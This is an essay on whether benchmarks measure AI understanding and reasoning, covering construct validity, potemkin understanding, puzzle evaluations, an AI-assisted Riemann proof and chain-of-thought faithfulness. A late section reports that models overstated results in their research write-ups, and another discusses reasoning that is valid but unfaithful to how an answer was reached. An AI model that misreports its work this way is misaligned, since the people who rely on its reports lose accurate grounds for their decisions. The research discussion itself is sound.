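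The critics had a reason to withdraw their acceptance of the test after a machine passed it. Winograd schemas had appealed to researchers because they seemed impossible to answer without knowledge of the world. But a program that only compared how often words occur together could do well on them, and hardly anyone would have said that such a program understands. In Carnap's terms, the critics had discovered that passing the test had low similarity to understanding. Some people accuse them of changing the standard, which would be fair if "understanding" had simply meant passing the test. The 100-metre race fails as a test of intelligence for the same sort of reason, though its flaw is immediately obvious.

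Whether a critic is moving the goalposts depends on her reasons. A good objection to a test applies no matter who passes it, and anyone could have found the clues in the schemas by counting words before any model did well. The critic should also be willing to accept the result of a repaired test. In 2019, researchers built WinoGrande, a much larger set from which they filtered out many questions with such clues. Models did worse on it at first, which suggests that the clues had been helping them, but later models did well on it too. A critic who rejects those later results needs a reason other than the clues.

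The clues don't prove that the models lacked understanding, either. They only show that a system could find many of the answers without it.

### From a word to a score

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe a scheme by Hanna Wallach and colleagues for building such tests more carefully. It starts with the *background concept*, the range of things people mean by a word. A software engineer who asks about a model's mathematical ability may want to know how accurate it will be in her application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. The builder picks a purpose and a context and writes a definition to suit them, called the *systematised concept*. She then designs the *measurement instrument*, which produces the *measurements*.

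These steps are close to Carnap's, and temperature shows how they fit together.

| Step | Carnap's counterpart | Warmth | A benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The word, from which the explicator picks out an explicandum | "Warmer" | "Understands" |
| Systematised concept | Explicatum | Temperature | The builder's stated definition |
| Measurement instrument | A way to apply the explicatum | Thermometer | Questions and a scoring rule |
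| Measurements | Results | Readings | Scores |

A strict operational definition equates the systematised concept with the instrument, as though temperature were just a thermometer reading. In a 1955 passage that Branford and Kraft quote, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that construct validation is needed when we interpret a test as a measure of something that is not "operationally defined".

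A benchmark can therefore go wrong because its questions measure the builder's definition poorly, as when a model can answer them from clues, or because the definition leaves out what the asker cared about. If a builder defines understanding a text as being able to answer factual questions about it, and shows that her benchmark measures exactly this, it would still be the wrong benchmark for our teacher, who wants to know whether a model would notice a mistake in the text. Checking the questions against the definition can't reveal this problem, because the definition itself is too narrow for her.

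Many benchmark builders don't define what they set out to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, then had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They found that 78.2% of the reviewed papers gave a definition.

Bean and colleagues judged 52.2% of the definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8% contested. They give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested concept. On these figures, about 41% of the benchmarks rested on a widely agreed definition, but elsewhere they give the 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, which would leave only about 30%. Most builders (61.2%) treated their concept as a combination of several abilities. This makes a single score harder to interpret, since two models with the same total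 may be good at different things.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and about a third (32.4%) compared models with people. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. These numbers are somewhat rough, because when Bean and colleagues had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, agreement between the reviews averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

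A benchmark that leaves "understanding" undefined is probably worse than one with a contested definition, because readers can't find out how far the builder's concept departs from theirs. Carnap would not have minded a contested definition, provided that the builder stated it and it served her purpose. Even a definition that researchers agree on may have little to do with what a teacher or a lawyer means by the word.

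### Why an exam for people may not work for a model

We rarely test people at length before saying they understand something. We ask them to explain the principle or say what would happen if one fact were different, or we give them one hard case. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that one reason we have the concept is that such probing lets us judge quickly how well someone will cope, even when we have no record of their past performance.

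Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask why a few questions are enough to test whether a person understands a concept, and whether they are enough to test a model. They argue that a few questions work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can spot the mistake from a single poem.

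They state this formally. Let X be all the texts that bear on a concept, such as possible examples of a haiku. An *interpretation* is a function f that labels each text valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct, and the set F_h contains every interpretation a human might have. A *keystone set* S is a smallest set of texts in X such that if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. A person who gets the keystone questions right must therefore have the right concept.

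Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is. Some have the right one, some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and some think any three-line poem will do. Then a single 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set, because only people with the right idea will reject it. Now suppose a model counts a poem as a haiku if it has three lines and mentions a season. If the 5-8-5 poem doesn't mention a season, the model rejects it too and passes. But the model would also reject a correct haiku about traffic that mentions no season. The test misses this mistake because it was designed to catch only the mistakes people make.

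Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages in the story about Potemkin. A model has it if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone set but f ≠ f*. They conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, is the same as F_h. It would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack.

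Exam scores are still useful if the argument is right. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source. The argument applies only to inferences from the exam to other tasks, which we make without much thought when the candidate is human. Bean and colleagues give an example of how such an inference can fail. A mathematics competition that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on those problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

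### Defining a concept and using it

To see whether models have such misunderstandings, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven of them on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 concepts from game theory (such as Nash equilibrium), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They used the definition of each concept as the keystone because they reasoned that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is.

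The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, in three ways:

- In the classification task, they judged whether an example was an instance of the concept.
- In the generation task, they produced an instance that met extra conditions, such as a theme or a required word.
- In the editing task, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

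The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to give guessing a rate of 1. The models therefore got about 28% of the classifications wrong. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models failed those tasks about 40% of the time.

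In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a verse that followed it, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme. To measure how common such conflicts are, the researchers had nine models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query to classify what it had written. Overall, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

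In a further experiment, each model wrote new questions related to MMLU questions it had answered correctly, answered them, and later marked the answers. It also marked versions to which it had deliberately added a mistake. Claude, for instance, correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they are third cousins, and later marked that answer wrong. Overall, the models rejected their own answers or accepted their deliberate mistakes about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did no better than average, although it had been very consistent about its own examples.

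Some failures may have little to do with understanding the concept. In the game theory part of the generation task, a model might have to construct a 3×3 payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A student who understands Pareto optimality could still get that wrong. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory but only 18% of those on psychological biases.

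### Would people do any better?

The argument depends on the claim that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test this claim on people. They considered whether the tasks were simply too hard, and responded with selected examples of mistakes that, in their view, people who understood the concept would not make.

In *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic objects that students often memorise definitions to pass exams without being able to apply them. Hannon's presidential candidate, who has memorised a paragraph on greenhouse gases, is a person of just this kind. The critic still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. (The post also gives lower failure rates for generation and editing, because it halves them as though they had been doubled.)

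The part on psychological biases shows why a human comparison matters. The models had to decide whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts showed particular biases, such as assuming that other people are more selfish than they really are. The correct answer was whatever most of three psychologists chose, so a model that agreed with the outvoted psychologist was marked wrong. Models did worse here than in game theory, getting between 31% and 41% of the answers wrong. It would be useful to know how many a well-informed person would get wrong.

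Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the complaint that a correct definition is too little evidence of understanding. In a supplementary analysis, they required a model to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly to pass. This only modestly improved its performance on ten further examples. The gap between defining a concept and applying it therefore isn't just a result of asking one question, but the analysis provides no evidence about people either.

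A better experiment would give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. Even if they also made many mistakes, the framework could still hold, since it requires only that people's mistakes follow a few patterns. A good definition should then predict success much better for people than for models.

The results are also dated. The seven models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2026. Newer models are far more capable, so they would probably fail less often. But better reasoning did not help on every task in the original experiment. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got only 9% of the game theory classifications wrong, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. And however well newer models do, people who write exams for humans still choose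 questions to catch human mistakes.

### Almost never giving a ridiculous answer

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding by performance alone, unlike people who want to look inside the model. Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, they hold that a concept means no more than its practical consequences, so if a system behaves in every way as if it understands, there is nothing further to find out about whether it does.

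Their definition always concerns a particular subject, which they represent as a set of questions Q together with the probability of each question coming up. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0 means that the answer is ridiculous. A system understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

- Its average score is at least a passing grade, such as 0.7.
- The probability of a ridiculous answer is below a very low limit, such as 0.001.

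"I don't know" can earn a high score for an open problem, but it would be a poor answer to 1 + 1. The second condition captures something that ordinary benchmarks miss. If a colleague gave excellent legal advice all morning and then told a client that contracts are only valid on Tuesdays, we would wonder whether the colleague understood the law. In a benchmark that reports the average, that remark would barely change the score.

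Checking that a model rarely gives ridiculous answers is also expensive. Suppose a model gives one in 1,000 questions. A test of 1,000 random questions would have a 37% chance of finding no ridiculous answers. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 2,000, a tester would need about 6,000 answers with no ridiculous ones. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 questions as a rule of thumb. If a person has to judge each answer at $10, that costs $100,000, and the tester has to pay again whenever the developer retrains the model.

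Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose asking for explanations so that a test needs fewer questions. If a model shows the procedure it uses to multiply, the tester can give it credit for every multiplication the procedure covers and use the remaining questions elsewhere. This works only if the model used the procedure and would use it every time, but the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested often explained a concept correctly without applying it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham anticipate some of this, so they don't accept just any convincing words as an explanation and suggest asking for computer code, which a tester can run.

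Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding a subject by how a system would do on all the questions about it. A test uses only a random sample of those questions, so its result can be wrong, and the definition is not operational in Bridgman's strict sense. The definition leaves out how the system produces its answers, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham would have to accept that Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, understands any subject the table covers.

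"Understanding Understanding" (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) concluded that language models did not understand any nontrivial subject, because they were unreliable and occasionally gave ridiculous answers. That conclusion applied to the models of the time, and anyone could use the paper's method to test it again.

### Instructions in invented languages

Leyton-Brown and Shoham don't mind how a model gets its answers, but many people do. A common view is that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. On the strong version of this view, they only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which. Ordinary benchmarks can't easily test this, because a sensible answer is usually also a statistically likely one.

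In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models, giving rules but no examples, and made sure that the correct output would look very unlikely as ordinary text. Surface clues therefore pointed away from the right answer, whereas the Winograd schemas went wrong because such clues pointed towards it.

One experiment gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English and asked them to write either an ordinary English story or a story in a new language built from those pairs. If models simply repeated what was in the prompt, the rare pairs would turn up about equally often in both stories. In GPT-4o's stories, they typically made up 57% of the letter pairs in the invented language and only 0.2% in English. OLMo and Qwen showed a similar gap. Llama, which had no further training in following instructions, did not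 reliably show one.

In other tests, the models had to add a second, irrelevant verb to their sentences and mark it with the ending "-qw", or translate sentences by unfamiliar rules. All the models produced some double verbs. Some translated whole sentences exactly, even in a version where the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the phrases, and it appeared in unrelated contexts, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

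This is good evidence against the strong parrot view, because one clear case of following an unfamiliar rule is enough to refute it. It also matters little that GPT-4o was an old model by then. But Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately made the tasks difficult and counted movement in the right direction as success, even when a model didn't follow a rule perfectly. They describe their result as proof that models can sometimes form abstractions based on meaning, not as evidence of human-like understanding. Someone who wants to know how often a model will follow an unusual instruction needs a different study.

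### What the scores can answer

The partners in the law firm want to know whether the system will cope with contracts they haven't checked. A benchmark score can help them if the questions resemble their contracts, but exam questions mostly don't. They would do better to follow Leyton-Brown and Shoham by testing the system on a random sample of their own past requests, including the strange ones, and counting disastrous drafts separately. The teacher could similarly test it on a mixture of sound proofs and subtly flawed ones. Neither would need to call the result "understanding". *Why We Care About Understanding* gives the example of Achilles, who excels in battle mainly because of his reflexes and strength rather than a good mental model of combat. A firm that only wants good contracts might likewise be content with a system that drafts them well without understanding them.

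A score is much weaker evidence about whether a system gets its answers in the right way. Chen and colleagues point out that if understanding depends on what is inside a system, a benchmark can provide only indirect evidence of it, and that this evidence gets worse when developers train the system to do well on the benchmark. Some tests narrow down the possible methods. The invented languages rule out simple repetition of surface patterns, at least in some cases, and the experiments on defining and using concepts suggest that a model can produce a definition without the grasp we would expect in a person. But a researcher who cares how a model reached an answer has to look inside the model.

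None of these scores would help the widow decide whether her chatbot means what it says or feels anything. Zimmerman and colleagues have shown that models can respond to the content of an instruction, which counts against the idea that they respond only to its surface form. Searle would reply that the man in the Chinese room could also follow unusual instructions if his book covered them. Nobody has shown that a system is more likely to feel grief if it answers more questions about grief correctly.

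A score also cannot establish who is to blame when an AI system gets a dose wrong, but it can be evidence of what the manufacturer knew and what it told the hospital. If the manufacturer reported 90% on a set of exam questions, the hospital had reason to ask how the system handles badly written charts. If the manufacturer claimed in its brochure that the system understands prescriptions, and the only support was the exam score, the hospital could fairly complain that the manufacturer had claimed more than anyone had tested.

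## Do benchmarks of "reasoning" tell people what they want to know?

A manufacturer that can't show that its system understands prescriptions might claim instead that the system reasons about them. But whether someone reasons depends on how they get an answer, and most benchmarks of reasoning record only whether the answer is right. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) complain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that developers still present such scores as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning" or "general reasoning ability".

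Whether the scores support those claims depends on what "reasoning" means, and researchers can choose from at least three concepts. A model might reason to the extent that it gets multi-step problems right. Reasoning might instead be a search that takes as many steps as the problem needs, or a group of skills that we expect to find alongside some abilities and not others.

### Right answers

Accuracy does well on Carnap's requirements of exactness and simplicity, since anyone can count right answers. It does worse on similarity to the ordinary concept of reasoning. One question in the exam benchmark MMLU asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. Someone who has learnt the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can answer at once, and someone who hasn't can hardly work it out. A question in another benchmark says that Sammy wants to go where the people are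 and asks where he might go. One of the options is "populated areas", which means nearly the same thing.

Nwadike and colleagues contrast these with a question about a study in which a special programme for children aged three to five improved their later success at school. The task is to find the flaw in concluding that every child should have such a programme. The answer is that many of the children in the study had already received some other education. To find this answer, we have to consider how each option would affect the conclusion.

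Even a question like this doesn't always require reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to work out the next problem, while the second may solve it mostly out of habit. If both get it right, their scores are the same.

### A search that stops when it finds something

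Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate ideas that connects a question to its answer. They credit John Locke with a similar view. Formally, a system starts with an input x and moves through states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on. It chooses each step based on the state it has reached, and stops at the first state sₖ that passes a test H(x, sₖ). The number of steps k therefore depends on the problem.

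To check whether 221 is prime, you might try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, then find that 13 divides it exactly and stop. With 222 you would stop at 2. By contrast, someone converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius subtracts 32, multiplies by 5 and divides by 9, whatever the temperature is.

This concept is closer than accuracy to what we mean by reasoning, because it excludes lucky guesses and memorised answers. But it seems to include too much. Nwadike and colleagues give looking for a file on a computer as an example of search, and few people would say that a program reasons when it goes through folders until it finds the right name.

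The concept is fruitful in Carnap's sense because it helps to state theorems. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, that it produces. Mathematicians have shown that, under certain assumptions, this is too little for some searches, but that a model can carry out any computation that fits in the number of intermediate steps it writes out. This explains why developers train models to write out long working before they answer.

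The definition is also exact, but it is hard to apply. To find out whether a system searched, we need evidence of the steps it took, which a score doesn't provide. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to examine the system's written working as well as its answer.

Their vocabulary could mislead an outsider. They use "comprehension" for answering by learned association, without a chain of steps, and rank it below reasoning. A client who heard that a system comprehends her contract but doesn't reason about it would probably think it had understood the hard part.

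### A place among other abilities

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) borrows the nomological network, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed for psychological tests in 1955. The network consists of concepts, the measurements that bear on them, and the laws or correlations that researchers expect to hold between them. A concept gets its meaning from its place in the network, so no single test defines it.

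Freiesleben's example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top that explains why people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. A researcher would apply the theory to AI models in four steps.

1. She writes down the network. Reasoning is a weighted combination of tasks such as continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism and planning. She expects it to rise with working memory and to be independent of emotional intelligence.
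2. She builds a benchmark for each task. One item might ask what comes after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. She checks that the items represent the task, that the models haven't seen them in training and that two benchmarks of the same task agree. If someone wants to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, she checks that they predict success at that.
3. She combines the task scores into a reasoning score for many models, and does the same for the other abilities. Then she compares the correlations with the ones she expected.
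4. If they don't match, she changes the benchmarks, the network or both.

Of the three concepts, this one comes closest to what Carnap asked for. A network explicitly ties reasoning to other concepts, as exactness requires, and it is fruitful if the expected correlations hold. But it is less simple, and it remains partly inexact as long as it specifies only that two abilities rise together, not by how much.

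Freiesleben starts from human psychology partly to keep the technical concept of reasoning similar to the everyday one. People who hear that a model reasons well will expect it to have the abilities of a person who reasons well, including ones that nobody tested. Those expectations are more likely to be right if the technical concept has the same connections to other abilities as the everyday one.

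Freiesleben prefers this account to two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores, which is hard to show for a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben thinks this approach explains too little about what reasoning is. But it suits the partners in the law firm, who have a particular conclusion in mind and don't need a theory of reasoning.

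### Blaming the test or changing the concept

Suppose a model scores extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as Freiesleben says some studies suggest. According to the network, the two should rise together. Perhaps the reasoning benchmark is faulty, for instance because the questions were in the training data. Or perhaps the benchmarks are fine, and reasoning in language models doesn't depend on working memory as it does in people. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

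If the researcher blames the benchmark, she keeps the concept and looks for better questions. Deleting the link with working memory instead changes what "reasoning" means, as Freiesleben acknowledges. A lawyer who reads that the model reasons well may still expect it to keep track of thirty witness statements, although the researcher's concept no longer implies that it can. The change may be good for research, but it will mislead the lawyer unless the researcher explains it.

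Freiesleben thinks researchers should often doubt the benchmarks first, because their builders have only begun to check them carefully. That is reasonable for now, but if researchers blamed the benchmark every time, no result could show that abilities are organised differently in models and in people.

### Looking for abilities in 4,395 models

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyses public results for 4,395 models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions, which range from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm. Kearns, who also worked on Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks, looked for the abilities behind the scores without deciding beforehand what they were. The method was factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why some scores rise and fall together.

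The standard version of the method produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the scores' shared variation and was linked to the models' size (their number of parameters). Kearns argued that researchers had mistaken size for an ability, so he built a version in which size influences the abilities. He also let scores follow a curve, since they level off near the top and can't fall much below the score expected from guessing.

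This version found three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. One mainly affected counting and reading simple formulas. Another affected logical deduction, but had a stronger effect on detecting sarcasm and judging causes. The third affected tasks that require a model to track events, or objects that people swap around.

The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, although Kearns largely credits taking size into account. When he used the curve and left size out, he found almost the same factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size did give a better balance between the model's fit and its complexity.

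He also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a group of questions he had held back. They did better than a rival method on 12 of the 19 groups, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.47, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

Logical deduction and keeping track of events both look like reasoning, but they fell mainly under different factors. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark results into the human abilities that Freiesleben starts from, but couldn't make them fit. Kearns concludes that researchers can't apply the human theory to language models without distorting it. These findings come from downloadable models released by March 2025, and Kearns used multiple-choice questions, so they may not hold for today's strongest systems. But they give a reason to doubt that a single "reasoning" score describes one ability.

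Starting from the scores also has a drawback. The factors come without names, and if a researcher calls the third one "reasoning", people will again expect of a model what they expect of a person.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by a team at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), set off a public argument about whether AI models reason. The team tested models trained to write out long working before answering. They used puzzles because they could make them harder step by step and check every move.

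Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the puzzles with five disks, but the models' success fell towards zero at around eight. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Near the point of failure they also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

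Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that long answers hit output limits and that models sometimes stop early on purpose. Small errors also add up over a long answer, so a model that gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, is less likely to complete a long solution without a mistake than a short one.

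| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The model's skill is the same in every row, but its results look like a collapse.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models failed too early for output limits to be the cause. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. A constant rate of slips also seems an unlikely cause, because a model that slipped about once in 40 moves would fail roughly half of the five-disk puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that models never hit an output limit when they had to write a whole solution at once.

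Lawsen was right about another puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river. Under the rules, six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the Apple team had scored models as failing when they didn't solve those versions. The revised paper keeps only the cases with fewer than six pairs and stresses that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

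In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removes most of the worry about output length, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Yet it could take 100 pairs across the river in a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

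The two sides also disagreed about what would count as reasoning. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues thought this would show little, since such programs are well known and probably in the training data. They compared the models with a student who complains about doing integration by hand in an exam when software could do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands.

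Someone who only needs the Tower of Hanoi disks moved would be happy with the program, but someone who wants to give a model a long routine job without tools would care more about the wrong moves. Lawsen wrote that the question was whether evaluations can "distinguish reasoning from typing", but the second person also needs the model to type accurately.

Later systems surpassed this result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built on language models that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which took more than a million moves. A single model with a constant error rate would have to make fewer than one error per 1.5 million moves or so to have an even chance of doing the same. The paper leaves to philosophers the question of whether a model that fails at long puzzles is "really" reasoning.

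Conclusions drawn from puzzles can become outdated within months. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 three leading models solved none of the 200 puzzles they tried in each of three benchmarks. By October, newer models almost always solved the hard puzzles in one of those benchmarks, a sudoku variant, in under a minute. The April puzzles of that type came from an earlier generator, so the comparison isn't exact. On a harder set of sudokus, the newer models still often returned no answer.

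### New problems with answers that anyone can check

Mathematics gives much better evidence than puzzles do of whether AI can solve hard problems. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on that tier, compared with about 5% for the best model in July 2025.

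The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt it. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) recounts. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof he had found with Claude.

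The proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, and that independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers the next day to confirm that every step is valid.

People want to know whether AI can solve new, extremely hard problems, and this shows that systems that include AI can do so when there is a reliable way to check the solution. The usual complaints about benchmarks don't apply, because nobody could have leaked a proof that didn't exist, and clues in the wording of a question can't lead to 17 million valid lines. It is less clear how to divide the credit. Alpöge, an expert, chose the problem and worked on it too, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude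 far outpaced me near the finish line".

The teacher with the unusual proof gets only part of an answer. If someone writes a pupil's proof in Lean, a computer can find the invalid step. But pupils write in English and leave things out, as professional mathematicians do. A person or model has to decide what the pupil meant and whether a gap is harmless, and the Riemann proof provides little evidence about that.

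### Work that nobody can check quickly

Evidence from actual research is less impressive. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that in much of AI research it isn't. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents had done all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

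Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a way of training AI. People had recently found a good method that the models hadn't been exposed to. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method.

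A recent human success is a high standard, since most researchers who look for a better training method presumably don't find one worth publishing. The low percentages therefore don't show that the models reason worse than a typical researcher. The more worrying finding is that the models' write-ups overstated the results. People who rely on a model in open-ended work usually start from its report when they decide whether to run another experiment, drop the idea or build on it.

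The partners in the law firm are in much the same position. Nobody has a proof-checker for contracts, and a bad clause may do no harm until a dispute years later. A system's success at mathematics is some reason to expect it to follow a complicated argument about liability, but a weaker reason to trust it to identify which of its drafts the partners should worry about.

### Do the stated steps produce the answer?

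A teacher who asks to see a pupil's working assumes that the pupil used it, but whether a language model used its written reasoning needs testing. Nwadike and colleagues call written reasoning valid if the steps are correct and fit together, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, and shows that step, gives a faithful but invalid argument, while a model can give a valid but unfaithful one by settling on an answer in some other way and then writing a good argument for it.

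To test whether a model's written working is faithful, a researcher can change a step and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model is adding up the cost of three £14 tickets and a £6 booking fee, and writes that the tickets cost £42, so the total is £48. The researcher changes £42 to £52 and lets the model continue. If it answers £58, it used the step. If it still answers £48, it may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The researcher would need to read what it wrote next to find out which.

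Nwadike and colleagues summarise mixed results. In some experiments, models often gave the same answer after researchers shortened the models' written reasoning or put errors into it. Later work found that longer explanations aren't necessarily more revealing. But Zaman and Srivastava argued in 2025 that many tests are too strict, because they count reasoning as unfaithful if it leaves out a clue that influenced the answer. Reasoning can omit a clue and still describe steps that mattered. Some researchers have trained models so that the answers depend more on the written steps.

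Nwadike and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should measure faithfulness and try to improve it rather than assume it. Until developers do, a model's written working is uncertain evidence that it searched for its answer, as Nwadike and colleagues' concept of reasoning requires.

The Riemann proof doesn't help here. Lean guarantees that its steps are valid, but the proof doesn't show how Alpöge and Claude found it.

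### Have the doubters redefined the word?

Someone who thinks that AI plainly reasons could now argue that critics who still deny it must have added conditions to the word after machines met the old ones. If a person had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2020, everyone would have called her a great reasoner without first asking whether her account of her thoughts was faithful, since people often explain their own thinking badly. Some brilliant mathematicians would also choose poor experiments or exaggerate their results, and we would say that they reason well but have poor judgement.

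Some reactions to the Riemann proof seem to fit this description. The introduction to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* announces a "radical new definition" of proof as something people can share, follow and gain insight from, and adds that the AI proofs have offered none of this. Readers who wanted to know whether anyone had settled the Riemann hypothesis could get the wrong answer.

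The complaint behind the definition would apply equally to an unreadable proof by a person, so it isn't just an excuse to exclude machines. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians made similar complaints in 1976, when two colleagues used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map.

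Buzzard can say this without redefining anything. The proof shows that the hypothesis is true but not why, and those are different questions. His colleague Terence Tao separates generating proofs from digesting them, which includes explaining them and finding the right proof rather than the first one. AI proofs also don't have to stay opaque. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

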